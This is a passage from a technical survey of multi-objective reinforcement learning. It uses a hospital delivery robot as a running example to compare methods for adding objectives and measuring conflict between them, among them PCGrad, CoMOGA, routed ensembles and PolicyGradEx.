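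Even that sum is not enough if moves can fail. In Ding and colleagues' test problem, a ship has to fly to another planet and back as quickly as possible, returning safely from at least 88 per cent of trips. A direct flight succeeds 90 per cent of the time each way, and a slower indirect one always succeeds. An agent that considers only the return leg will fly it directly, because 90 per cent meets the threshold. It then has to fly out indirectly, and the trip takes 19.9 units of time on average. Flying out directly and back indirectly is just as safe and takes 14.5. To find that plan, the agent has to account for the trips that failed on the way out, which a running total from a successful trip does not include.

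### An objective added during use

Vamplew and Foale do not discuss objectives that arrive after training, so this is an inference from their argument. Suppose the hospital sets a limit of 100 units of noise per night. The value of a night now depends on whether its total noise stays under the limit, so the robot needs to keep a running total. Measuring the noise requires a microphone or a reward model trained on labelled steps. The policy also needs an input for the running total, which a robot trained only on speed and battery doesn't have.

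If the hospital introduces the limit at two in the morning, the robot may already have made 70 units of noise that nobody measured. In Kim and colleagues' method, accumulated reward starts at zero in each episode. Starting the noise count at zero at that point would let the robot make another 100 units, for a total of 170. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar running total, called stock, whose starting value the designer can choose. Changing this value let a single trained agent finish Pong with various requested scores. An operator could likewise enter 70 as the starting value, if the robot's logs allowed a good estimate and its training had covered such starting values. Waiting until the next evening would be simpler, because the true total would then be zero.

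The hospital could instead penalize the robot for each step above a certain loudness. This fits a third criterion that Mertens and colleagues describe, which applies the utility function to the reward at each step and then adds up the results. With this penalty, the robot needs no record of earlier noise. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether patients are bothered by loud moments or by the total noise over the night.

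A weighted sum avoids the problem. The robot still needs a noise signal or labels to learn the new behaviour. But once its weights are fixed and it has stopped learning, it can drive quietly without measuring noise, and its best action doesn't depend on the noise it made before two o'clock.

No method can learn a reward from a signal that never exists. In a *monitored* Markov decision process, the agent does not always observe its reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls the case where it never does "hopeless", because any policy could be the best. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers partial gaps, such as when a human supervisor leaves the room but the task stays the same. Its agent assumes the worst about outcomes it can never observe. A robot built this way might avoid any corridor where its microphone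 does not work, even if driving there would disturb nobody.

### What each method needs to take on a new objective

Yang and colleagues' network needs only new preference weights, while forward-backward methods need either a formula for the new reward or stored steps labelled with that reward.

An agent given reward labels may still end up with a poor policy. The usual procedure fits the new reward to the agent's features by least squares, which minimises the total squared error. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that this favours the most common states. If only a few stored states have a high reward, the fit may rank them below ordinary ones. Their method starts from the least-squares answer and adjusts it to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states. With forward-backward features, the success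 rate rose from 77.5 to 88.8 per cent on one maze task but fell from 51.5 to 45.7 per cent on another. The features stay fixed, so the method cannot help with a reward that they cannot express.

Live rewards can replace the labelled data. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, start with a trained forward-backward agent and no information about the new reward. After each step, their method, OpTI-BFM, finds the reward functions that fit the rewards received so far and follows the policy that could earn the most under any of them. On three simulated robots with four tasks each, it matched the standard procedure within five episodes, using 5,000 rewarded steps instead of 50,000 labelled ones. The proof that it approaches the best policy assumes that the features can express the reward. A hospital would also have to accept some poor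 driving while the robot tested different possible rewards.

According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), most research assumes that rewards are available both in meta-training and when the agent adapts. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes the need for rewards during adaptation, but its agents adapt to changed dynamics, such as different physical properties in a walking robot. A robot can detect a worn wheel from its own movements, but not a new objective such as keeping quiet for the night staff.

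*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) needs only a written description of the task. A video model turns an instruction such as "do lunges" into a sequence of images, and the system finds the most similar images in the agent's recorded experience. It then selects the policy whose visits to states best match that sequence, with no reward labels or further training. This suits behaviour that is visible on video, but quiet and loud driving may look the same. The resulting policy imitates the images, and the method provides no noise value to weigh against speed and battery.

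| Method | Signal needed for the change | Change it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope Q-learning, PD-MORL | New weights | New weights only |
| Successor features, forward-backward methods, MORL-FB | Reward formula or labelled stored steps | New reward that the features can express |
| OpTI-BFM | Live rewards for a few episodes | New reward that the features can express |
| MAML, RL² | Live rewards for a few episodes | New weights or rewards like those in meta-training |
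| CORe3 | Live rewards for the new objective during long training | New reward, including one the old features cannot express |
| Auction, same kind of objective | Description of the target, such as its position and deadline | New target |
| Auction or W-learning, different kind of objective | Live rewards to train a new policy | New reward, including one the old features cannot express |
| RLZero | Written description and recorded experience | Behaviour that can be shown in images |

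After the change, most of these agents can run without rewards if the user's preferences are a weighted sum. RL² is an exception because its network takes the last reward as an input at every step. A Pareto-conditioned network also needs live rewards, or predictions of them, because it subtracts each reward from the return the user requested. If the microphone failed halfway through the night, a robot using this network could no longer track how much of its noise allowance was left.

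## Measuring conflict between objectives

Before adding a noise reward, an operator would want to know how badly it will conflict with speed and battery use. Researchers use "conflict" for three things. Two objectives have conflicting gradients if, at the network's current parameters, the update that helps one hurts the other. They show negative transfer if training them together gives worse results than training them separately. They involve a real trade-off if no attainable policy is best for both. In the earlier example, no policy combined A's speed of 10 with C's battery value of 9.

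The experiments on all three either train an agent on a fixed set of objectives together or vary the weights on those objectives. None adds an objective to an already trained agent.

### How one kind of conflict occurs without another

Suppose a policy has two parameters, x and y. Its return is −½x² for speed and −½(0.8y − 0.6x)² for quietness. Both returns reach their maximum of 0 at (0, 0), so there is no trade-off. But at (−1, −2), the gradient is (1, 0) for speed and (−0.6, 0.8) for quietness, and a small step along either gradient lowers the other objective's return. Small steps along the sum of the two gradients still lead to (0, 0), so joint training maximizes both returns.

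The one-parameter example from meta-learning, with targets at −1 and +1, shows the reverse. No value of the parameter suits both targets, so there is a trade-off. But if training starts at 5, both gradients point the same way until the parameter reaches 1, so an engineer who checked them early in training would find no conflict.

Two objectives can trade off without causing negative transfer if the policy takes preference weights as an input, because one network can then learn a different behaviour for each weighting. Without that input, the network learns a single behaviour, so it will do worse on at least one objective than a network trained on that objective alone.

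*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), a supervised learning study, describes negative transfer with almost no gradient conflict. Its network predicted both the hardness and the electrical resistivity of alloys, and the cosine between the two gradients averaged −0.0002, or practically perpendicular. When the resistivity data grew from 5,000 samples to 25,000, the hardness score (R², where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.866 to 0.756. The larger resistivity dataset may have crowded out the hardness data.

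### Gradient cosine and gradient surgery

The cosine of the angle between two gradients is the standard measure of gradient conflict:

cos φ = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if their cosine is negative. For (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1, it is −0.6. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

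g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

The speed gradient becomes (1, 0) + 0.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48). This is perpendicular to the quietness gradient, so a small step along it no longer makes the robot louder. The quietness gradient becomes (0, 0.8) in the same way, and the update is the sum of the two, (0.64, 1.28). PCGrad changes gradients only if they conflict. With more than two objectives, it repeats the projection for each gradient against the others in random order.

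In this example, PCGrad has the same effect as a higher learning rate. The original gradients sum to (0.4, 0.8), and the new update is 1.6 times as long in the same direction. With two conflicting gradients, PCGrad changes the update's direction only if their lengths differ. If the speed gradient were (10, 0), the plain sum would be (9.4, 0.8), which would make the robot louder. The projected gradients would be (6.4, 4.8) and (0, 0.8), and their sum, (6.4, 5.6), would improve both objectives.

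Yu and colleagues also hold that conflicting gradients do no harm on their own. They expect harm when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the curvature is high, so that the gradients change quickly along the step. The dominant objective then gains less than its gradient predicts, while the other loses more. Their theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step does at least as well as an ordinary one. One condition is

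cos φ ≤ −2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

If the lengths are equal, the right-hand side is −1, so a cosine of −0.6 does not meet the condition. If the lengths are 10 and 1, the right-hand side is about −0.2, so the same cosine meets it. The other conditions require high curvature and a large enough step.

Yu and colleagues report that PCGrad achieves an absolute improvement of more than 30 per cent over earlier approaches on multi-task reinforcement learning problems. PCGrad can stall if the cosine between two task gradients is exactly −1, because both projected gradients are then zero, but Yu and colleagues expect the noise in sampled gradients to prevent this in practice.

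### What gradient conflict predicts

The most relevant evidence comes from simulated robots. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) combined PCGrad with PPO and a separate value estimate for each reward term. Across 13 standard tasks, they measured the average number of reward-term pairs with conflicting gradients during training. Tasks with more conflicting pairs tended to show larger gains over ordinary PPO, with a rank correlation of 0.736. A quadcopter task with an average of 0.15 conflicting pairs gained about 1 per cent, while a humanoid task with 3.13 gained about 19 per cent, from a reward of 277 to 330.

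Tasks with more reward terms have more pairs that can conflict, so part of this correlation may reflect the number of terms rather than how strongly they oppose each other. Munn and colleagues also created many variants of two tasks, in which a humanoid had to run or throw in a particular style. Within each group of variants, they found no significant correlation. Many variants combined objectives that can't be met together, such as using minimal energy while taking the longest strides, and no change to the gradients can remove that trade-off.

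The method also gives task rewards priority over regularisers, such as a penalty on motor torque. When their gradients conflict, it changes only the regulariser's. Without this rule, the method did about as well on the standard tasks but much worse than ordinary PPO on the throwing variants. An operator who added a penalty for noisy movement would have to classify it as a task reward or a regulariser. If it were a regulariser, its gradient could never oppose the speed reward's, so the robot would become quieter only where that didn't slow it down.

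In image recognition, the link between gradient conflict and negative transfer is weaker. *ForkMerge* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2023) measured how much an extra task changed a network's performance on a target task. It calls negative transfer weak if a better weight on the extra task could avoid it, and strong if every positive weight does harm. The change in performance did not correlate strongly with the cosine between the two tasks' gradients, and negative transfer could be worse when the gradients agreed closely. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, can also conflict with the target task's gradient yet improve results on new data by reducing overfitting. The paper found negative transfer more likely when the extra task made the training data less like the test data. That explanation may matter less for a robot that learns in the building where it works.

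Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, found that models with very frequent gradient conflicts usually performed poorly, but that lower conflict levels said little about performance. Conflicts often became more common late in training, while the loss was still falling. Network size barely affected conflicts, but it could determine whether joint training helped. On photographs and sketches, small jointly trained networks did worse than separately trained ones, while large ones did better. On six image domains, a small network averaged 46.8 per cent accuracy when it minimised the plain average of the losses and 42.8 per cent with PCGrad, although Royer and colleagues note that PCGrad was not designed for multiple domains. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) also concludes that the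 effect of gradient conflict on training loss cannot by itself explain transfer.

Gradient cosine is therefore more useful for adjusting training in progress than for predicting its result. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to track the share of objective pairs in conflict during training, and adjusts the smoothness of a Chebyshev scalarisation based on that share. The hospital's operator could estimate the noise gradient from one batch of deliveries, but the estimate would apply only to the next small update.

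### Pareto stationarity and conflict-averse updates

A policy is Pareto stationary if some set of non-negative weights, summing to one, makes the weighted gradients cancel out. No direction then improves every objective at once, at least for small steps. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Study of Conflict-Avoidant Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far a policy is from this condition by the smallest value of

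‖λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …‖²

over all such weights λ. For (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), the smallest value comes from equal weights, which give the vector (0.2, 0.4) and a squared length of 0.2. That shortest vector is also the conflict-avoidant direction, which makes the smallest improvement among the objectives as large as possible for a step of its length. Here, speed and quietness improve at the same rate along it.

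Wang and colleagues prove how much data their algorithm needs to come within ε of stationarity, apart from errors in its value estimates. The amount grows as 1/ε⁵ if the algorithm follows the conflict-avoidant direction closely and as 1/ε³ if it does so only loosely. Halving ε therefore takes 32 times as much data in the first case and 8 times as much in the second.

If returns vary smoothly with the parameters, every policy on the Pareto front is stationary, but policies far from the front can be stationary too. In the two-parameter example, the speed gradient is zero wherever x = 0, so putting all the weight on speed makes (0, −2) stationary, even though (0, 0) is just as fast and quieter.

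The same weakness affects added objectives. Suppose training has brought the policy to a stationary point for speed and battery. If the operator then adds noise reduction as an objective, the policy is still stationary, because the weighted gradients still sum to zero when the old objectives keep their weights and noise reduction gets a weight of zero. The conflict-avoidant direction is then zero, and a method that follows it exactly would never make the robot quieter.

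*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoMOGA, which turns each objective into a constraint. It looks for the smallest step that improves every objective by a required amount and respects safety limits, such as keeping a robot's body balanced. The required amount is larger for objectives the user cares about more. If the step is too long, CoMOGA shortens it. As long as the policy is within the safety limits, the update opposes no objective's gradient. If the policy breaks a limit, the next step deals only with safety. With finitely many states and actions, a slightly modified version converges to a policy that no other safe policy dominates.

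CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume on all the tasks with safety limits and on three of the six tasks without them. Kim and colleagues warn that refusing to let any objective get worse may restrict the policies to a narrow part of the front. This would also be a problem for an operator who has policy A and wants the much quieter D. The operator would have to give up speed to reach D, which a weighted sum allows but CoMOGA tries to prevent.

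### The objective conflict coefficient

Gradients describe the policy the agent has now. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang instead compare the best policies for different preferences, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*. They assume that K basis policies are enough to reproduce the best policy for any preference weights, in the sense that its occupancy is a mixture of theirs. Let d_k be the occupancy of basis policy k at one step of the episode, written as probabilities over state-action pairs, and let d̄ be the average over all K policies. The objective conflict coefficient is

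Γ = max Σ (d_k − d̄)² / d̄

where the sum runs over state-action pairs and the maximum is over policies and steps.

Suppose one policy always uses the first of two corridors and another always uses the second. Their occupancies are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), and the coefficient is 0.5²/0.5 + 0.5²/0.5 = 1. If the occupancies are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the average is the same but the coefficient is 0.3²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.5 = 0.36. Identical policies give 0, and the maximum for K policies is K − 1.

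The coefficient affects how useful shared data are. To evaluate one basis policy using steps drawn equally from all the basis policies, the agent must give more weight to steps typical of that policy, which makes the estimate noisier. The upper bound on the estimate's squared error grows by a factor of 1 + Γ. Keeping that bound unchanged takes twice as much data when the two policies use separate corridors, but only 1.36 times as much when they overlap as above.

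Zhang and colleagues use this to bound regret, which here means the total return the agent loses over T episodes by not using the best policy for each episode's weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of their theoretical algorithm is at most proportional to

H √( C (1 + Γ) T log(K|F|T/δ) )

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, |F| is the number of candidate value functions for each basis policy, and C measures how hard it is for one exploration strategy to cover everything the candidate policies might do. Raising Γ from 0 to 1 increases the bound by about 41 per cent.

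They also construct problems in which every algorithm's expected regret is at least proportional to H√((1 + Γ)T), which matches the upper bound's dependence on Γ. In these problems, each objective has its own branch of the environment, and nothing the agent learns in one branch helps in another. Γ is always K − 1, so these problems can't be used to separate the effect of conflict from the effect of needing more policies.

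Zhang and colleagues tested how realistic the basis assumption is by measuring how far the best policies' occupancies were from the nearest mixture of basis policies. In a small grid world with a curved front, this residual averaged 0.186 with three basis policies and almost zero with 21. On MO-Hopper, the simulated hopping robot, it was 0.443 with three policies and still 0.231 with 15.

A relaxed version of the theorem allows a residual of ε but adds a term proportional to HεT to the bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum return of an episode is H. A residual of 0.231 could therefore lower the agent's return by 23 per cent of the maximum in every episode, however long it trained. The three policies that the practical algorithm learned on MO-Hopper had a residual of 1.33, so the bound would allow a loss larger than the maximum return and would guarantee nothing.

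### Routed ensembles

That practical algorithm trains a small set of policies, called a routed ensemble. In each round, it draws preference weights and records episodes from the policies. It then estimates how well each policy would score on each recorded episode under those weights, assigns the episode to the policy with the highest score, and trains each policy only on its own episodes. For the hospital robot, one policy might specialise in fast driving and another in saving the battery, so episodes that suit one would not disturb the other. (The trajectory attribution in the paper's title estimates which episodes help or harm training.)

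On the simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues built the ensemble on Q-Pensieve, one of MORL-FB's strongest competitors. They also tested an ensemble that assigned episodes to policies at random. The figures are hypervolumes.

| Simulated robot | Q-Pensieve alone | Random assignment | Routed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (× 10⁶) | 4.85 | 3.17 | 5.17 |
| Hopper (× 10⁷) | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.83 |
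| Ant (× 10⁷) | 1.83 | 1.81 | 2.03 |

Random assignment never beat Q-Pensieve alone, so the gain comes from the routing, not just from having more policies. On Hopper and Ant, however, the gain over Q-Pensieve is smaller than the spread of Q-Pensieve's own results. On ten robot-arm tasks, the routed ensemble succeeded 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 82.0 per cent for the best existing method. Gains were small when the ensemble fine-tuned language models on a public preference dataset. Hypervolume was 0.54 against 0.51 on one model and 0.35 against 0.34 on another.

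Another experiment tested whether routing helps more when Γ is higher. As Zhang and colleagues moved two goals further apart, Γ rose from 0 to 0.74 and then to 1.00, while the regret that routing saved rose from 0 to 5.8 and then to 36.0. The saving increased with Γ, as the theory suggests, but Γ was a poor guide to its size. Between the last two settings, √(1 + Γ) grew by only 7 per cent, while the saving grew sixfold. Γ depends on where the policies go and does not account for how much reward is at stake there. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds do not directly cover the routed algorithm.

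The value of Γ also depends on how researchers measure it. The definition uses the step where the policies' visits differ most, but the paper's appendix describes a measurement that averages each policy's visits over the whole episode. Suppose two policies visit the same states for 99 of 100 steps and different rooms on the remaining step. Γ is then 1 under the definition and 0.01 under the averaged measurement.

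An operator could not use the coefficient to decide whether to add noise as an objective, because its definition requires the optimal policies, which nobody has before training. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used policies trained on each objective alone. The hospital would have to train a robot purely for quietness and then compare where it went with where the fast robot and the frugal robot went. The result might explain why the three objectives were hard to combine, but by then the operator would have done much of the training that a forecast was supposed to avoid. Affinity estimates are meant to provide that forecast with less computation.

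## Estimating conflict before objectives are trained together

The most direct way to learn which objectives suit each other is to train an agent on every combination and compare the results. A set of n objectives has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, so ten objectives have 1,023. Training on MT10, a set of ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, took 12 hours in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*. At that rate, one machine would need about 17 months to try every subset, and an eleventh task would double the time.

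Testing only pairs would take 45 runs, but results from pairs can be poor predictors of results for larger groups. In *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how much higher a policy's loss was in testing than in training. On Meta-World, this gap grew as they went from one task to three, then shrank as they added more.

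Their method, PolicyGradEx, trains one policy on all the objectives and then estimates the result for any subset without training again. (Two of the authors later worked on routed ensembles.)

### How PolicyGradEx scores a subset

Zhang and colleagues call the starting policy a meta-policy, although it comes from ordinary joint training and not from the two loops of MAML. This policy runs on each task, for 2,048 steps per task in their tests. For every step, the algorithm stores two things:

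- the gradient g = ∇ log π(a|s) from the policy-gradient update
- the advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than usual for that task.

A gradient has one number per network parameter, often millions in total. Multiplying gradients by a random matrix shrinks each one to 400 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between them.

If the parameters then change by a small amount Δθ, the log-probability of a stored action changes by about g · Δθ. A good change makes this positive for actions with a positive advantage and negative for the others. The algorithm treats this as a classification problem. Each stored step has a label y, which is +1 or −1 depending on the sign of A, and a weight |A|. For a given subset of objectives, logistic regression finds the Δθ that minimises the average of

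|A| log(1 + exp(−y g · Δθ))

over the steps from those objectives. The subset's score is the lowest average loss with its sign flipped, so higher is better. Each regression takes seconds.

Suppose the hospital robot accelerates in a corridor, the shrunken gradient is the single number 1, and the advantage is +1 for speed and −1 for quietness. For speed alone, a large positive Δθ brings the loss close to zero. For both objectives together, the lowest average loss is log 2, or 0.69, at Δθ = 0. If accelerating were only slightly noisy, with an advantage of −0.25 for quietness, the lowest average loss would be 0.31. Unlike gradient cosine, which compares two averaged gradients, this regression uses each step separately and works for any number of objectives.

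### From scores to an affinity matrix

PolicyGradEx scores a random sample of subsets. The affinity between two objectives is the average score of all the sampled subsets that contain both. Suppose the sample for the hospital robot includes every pair and the full set, with these scores:

- speed and battery: −0.6
- speed and quietness: −0.9
- battery and quietness: −0.3
- all three: −0.9

Speed and battery appear together in the first and last subsets, so their affinity is (−0.6 − 0.9)/2 = −0.75. Each diagonal entry is the average over all subsets that contain that objective, so the speed entry is (−0.6 − 0.9 − 0.9)/3 = −0.8.

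| | Speed | Battery | Quietness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | −0.80 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| Battery | −0.75 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Quietness | −0.90 | −0.60 | −0.70 |

To evaluate a grouping, the algorithm adds up the entries within each group, divides by the number of objectives in the group, and sums over the groups. Putting battery with quietness and leaving speed alone gives

(−0.60 − 0.70 − 0.60 − 0.60)/2 − 0.80 = −2.05

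Pairing speed with battery gives −2.15, and pairing speed with quietness gives −2.25, so the first grouping is better. With many objectives, finding the exact best grouping takes too long. The algorithm therefore solves an easier version of the problem, in which objectives can belong partly to several groups, and then rounds the answer.

The operator would then train one policy for speed and another for battery and quietness. This split makes sense for separate tasks, such as opening a drawer and pushing a block. It is less useful for a robot that has to be fast and quiet in the same corridor, because the speed policy would ignore noise.

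The matrix also does not show whether two objectives are better off together than apart. Battery and quietness are each other's best partners at −0.60, but if each scored −0.1 alone, training them together might still do harm. Zhang and colleagues define negative transfer with the inequality

R_{i,j}(θ) < (R_i(θ) + R_j(θ))/2

where R is the expected return. As printed, this can never hold, because they define the left-hand side as the average on the right. They presumably mean to compare a jointly trained policy with two separately trained ones, and that comparison needs scores for single objectives as well as pairs.

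The scores also depend on units, as bids do in the auction. Multiplying the noise reward by ten lowers the score of every subset in which noise conflicts with the other objectives, so an engineer would first have to put the advantages on a common scale.

### How good the estimates are

The regression assumes that log-probabilities change linearly with the parameters. To check this, Zhang and colleagues adapted the policy to ten random subsets of five tasks. When the parameters had moved by 1 per cent, the error was below 1 per cent in three environments and 2.04 per cent in Highway, a driving simulator. When they had moved by around 5 per cent, the error was up to 10 per cent.

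This measure makes the approximation look better than it is. It divides the squared error by the square of the whole log-probability instead of the square of the change. If an action's log-probability goes from −1.0 to −1.1, a forecast of no change would have an error of 0.1²/1.1², or only 0.8 per cent.

A better test is whether the method finds the right groups. Zhang and colleagues fully trained policies on different subsets of tasks, grouped the tasks by the rewards those policies earned, and compared these groups with PolicyGradEx's. The normalised mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings are identical, was 0.76 on Meta-World and 0.73 on LunarLander, a moon-landing task, while random groups scored about 0.2. For comparison, if ten tasks form groups of four, three and three, moving one task from the largest group to another gives 0.79. The estimated groups were therefore close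 to those found by full training, and finding them took 21 to 26 times less computation, with larger savings on deeper networks.

The next table compares policies that use these groups with several alternatives. The Meta-World figures are success rates (%), and the others are average rewards. In the CartPole task, a cart balances a pole.

| Environment | Plain joint training | Best specialised multi-task method | Random groups | Groups by gradient similarity | PolicyGradEx groups |
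|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 71.3 | 84.0 | 58.2 | 69.6 | 94.0 |
| CartPole | 145.9 | 144.5 | 144.1 | 142.0 | 159.2 |
| Highway | 140.0 | 141.3 | 143.4 | 135.6 | 153.5 |
| LunarLander | 53.8 | 66.1 | 73.1 | 80.8 | 82.8 |

The size of the paper's reported gain depends on the comparison. The abstract gives an average gain of 16 per cent over existing methods, while the text gives 21 per cent for Meta-World and 7 per cent for the other three environments. The gains over the best alternative in each row are 12, 9, 7 and 2 per cent. The 2 per cent gain, on LunarLander, is well within the noise, because the standard deviation there was 6.9 for both groupings.

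The Meta-World result is the strongest. Extra networks cannot explain PolicyGradEx's gain there. It used three networks and most of its rivals used one, but random groups, also with three networks, did worse than a single network. Its 94.0 per cent is also higher than the 85.6 per cent that routed ensembles later achieved on the same benchmark, though the routed-ensemble paper omits the earlier result from its comparison.

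None of these experiments adds an objective, however. Zhang and colleagues define the problem so that all tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in reward, but three of their four environments keep the reward the same and vary the dynamics. The CartPole tasks differ in pole length, the Highway tasks in traffic density and the LunarLander tasks in gravity. In these environments, they took one task from each group, trained a policy on those tasks with MAML, and let it adapt for 200 steps to each of 50 unseen tasks. The results are evidence that affinity scores help to choose a varied set of physical conditions for meta-training.

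The Meta-World tasks differ in reward as well as dynamics, but the arm performs one task at a time, so any conflict between them is negative transfer, not a trade-off. The starting policy had also trained on all ten tasks before PolicyGradEx predicted how smaller groups would perform, so the method can guide a second round of training but not the initial decision to add a task.

### Interactions that pairs cannot show

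An affinity matrix has one number for each pair of objectives, so it cannot represent an effect that occurs only when three are trained together. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) addresses this by fitting a nonlinear function to the scores of whole subsets. In experiments ranging from language models to robot control, the correlation between its estimates and leave-one-out results was 25 per cent higher than for earlier methods. A leave-one-out result is the change in performance when researchers remove one task and train again.

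The routed-ensemble paper applies the same idea to objectives and to recorded episodes. It writes each subset S as a list of ones and zeros that shows which objectives are present, and uses PolicyGradEx to score a sample of subsets S₁, S₂ and so on. The prediction for any other subset is

g(S) = Σ α_i exp(−γ ‖S_i − S‖²)

Here ‖S_i − S‖² is the number of objectives that are in one subset but not the other. The experiments use γ = 0.1, so a sampled subset that differs from S by one objective gets a factor of 0.90, and one that differs by five gets 0.61. Kernel ridge regression finds the coefficients α_i by fitting the known scores while keeping the function smooth. The predicted effect of adding objective j to a target objective is g({target, j}) − g({target}).

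One test shows why the curvature can matter. Twelve objectives each reward movement towards a different hour on a clock face, and the target is 12 o'clock. The objectives at 3 and 9 reward movement in opposite directions. Neither helps with the target alone, but combining them adds a large bonus for moving towards 12. A linear model gives each objective a fixed contribution, so it can't represent a bonus that requires both. The rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.91 for the kernel method and 0.16 for the linear model.

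The researchers built that problem to contain such an interaction, and the advantage was much smaller on ordinary benchmarks. The correlation was 0.41 on a set of grid-world tasks, compared with 0.37 for the best rival, and 0.80 on MT10, compared with 0.71. The paper reports a 50 per cent improvement, but the relative gains over the best rival on each benchmark are 11 and 13 per cent.

Trajectory attribution applies the same procedure to episodes instead of objectives. It predicts how the policy would change if certain episodes were left out of training, which could help an engineer find the deliveries that make the robot behave worse. On the treasure-hunting grid and the fruit tree, two tasks with real trade-offs, it scored 0.75 and 0.81, compared with 0.70 and 0.75 for the best alternative method. It requires existing episodes and a starting policy trained on every objective, so these predictions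 also come after joint training.

### Predicting the next improvement to the front

Xu, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*, make forecasts during training to decide what to train next. Their algorithm keeps a population of policies. For each policy and each objective, it predicts how much the objective will improve after a fixed number of further iterations if its preference weight is w:

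Δ(w) = A (e^{a(w−b)} − 1)/(e^{a(w−b)} + 1) + c

This is an S-shaped curve that rises with the weight and levels off at both ends. The algorithm fits the constants A, a, b and c to records of how training under different weights changed similar policies. It then picks the combinations of policy and weights that should most improve the front, judged by hypervolume and sparsity, trains them, and adds the results to its records.

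Policy B from the earlier example is worth (6, 6) on speed and battery. If both curves have A = 2, a = 10, b = 0.5 and c = 0, the model predicts that weights of (0.8, 0.2) would raise speed by 1.8 and lower battery by 1.8, giving a new policy worth (7.8, 4.2). Adding it to policies A, B and C would raise the hypervolume by about 4.0. Weights of (0.6, 0.4) would lead to (6.9, 5.1) and raise it by 2.8. If the algorithm considered only hypervolume, it would choose weights of (0.8, 0.2).

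The model forecasts trade-offs only a short way ahead, and only for new weights on old objectives. Each curve predicts one objective from that objective's weight alone. With three objectives, moving weight from battery to noise would leave the predicted speed unchanged, so the model cannot show that noise conflicts with speed more than battery does. If noise were newly added, there would be no records of training with a positive noise weight, and the operator would have to do such training to collect them.

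Good forecasts may not make up for the amount of training a whole population needs. In the routed-ensemble paper, which gave each method 500,000 steps, the algorithm's hypervolume was less than a tenth of Q-Pensieve's on the simulated four-legged robot and about three quarters of Q-Pensieve's on the hopping robot.

Liu and Qian (2021) combined this kind of prediction with meta-learning. According to Rachman and colleagues, Liu and Qian's predictor chooses the weights predicted to improve the front most, and the meta-policy trains on a single control task under those different weights. This method also covers only changes in the weights.

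### Contradictions in the objectives themselves

Some conflicts can be detected before any training. *CACTUS* (Das and Endert, 2021) checks for them in objectives that people write for classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. A user can list items that are good examples of a category, items that belong in the same category, items the classifier must get right, and items to ignore. CACTUS checks every pair of lists for shared items and displays the overlaps that could be contradictions. For example, no classifier can satisfy a user who lists the same picture as a good example of a dog and of a cat.

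Das and Endert illustrate this with an analyst who wants to predict cancer death rates in US counties. The tool finds 39 records that the analyst has marked both as similar to one another and as examples of particular categories. Accuracy on held-out data eventually rises from 69 to 95 per cent, but the analyst also rewrites several objectives and adds examples, so the improvement cannot be attributed to removing conflicts alone.

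Of the methods in this section, only CACTUS can warn of a conflict before a model exists, and only of a narrow kind. A similar check could warn the hospital's operator that "deliver to room 3" contradicts "never enter room 3". It could not detect that driving fast is noisy, because the noise depends on the motors and the floor, not on how the objectives are worded. Das and Endert call such conflicts "after-model conflicts", since they appear only once a model has been trained, and exclude them from CACTUS's scope.

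### Forecasting an objective that the agent has never seen

A fitted kernel model cannot forecast the effect of noise if none of its sampled subsets contained noise. Adding noise to a subset S increases its distance from every sampled subset by exactly one, so

g(S with noise) = e^{−γ} g(S)

With γ = 0.1, the prediction is 90 per cent of the old one whatever the new objective is, so a reward for quietness and a reward for loudness would get the same prediction.

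PolicyGradEx is more promising, because its stored gradients depend on the policy, the states and the actions but not on the rewards. If speed and battery training has left a log of steps from the current policy, an operator could proceed as follows:

1. Label each stored step with its noise reward, using a microphone recording, a formula or a reward model.
2. Add up the noise rewards that followed each step and subtract the usual total from that state, which gives the advantage for noise.
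3. Run the same regression for noise alone, for noise with each old objective, and for all three together.

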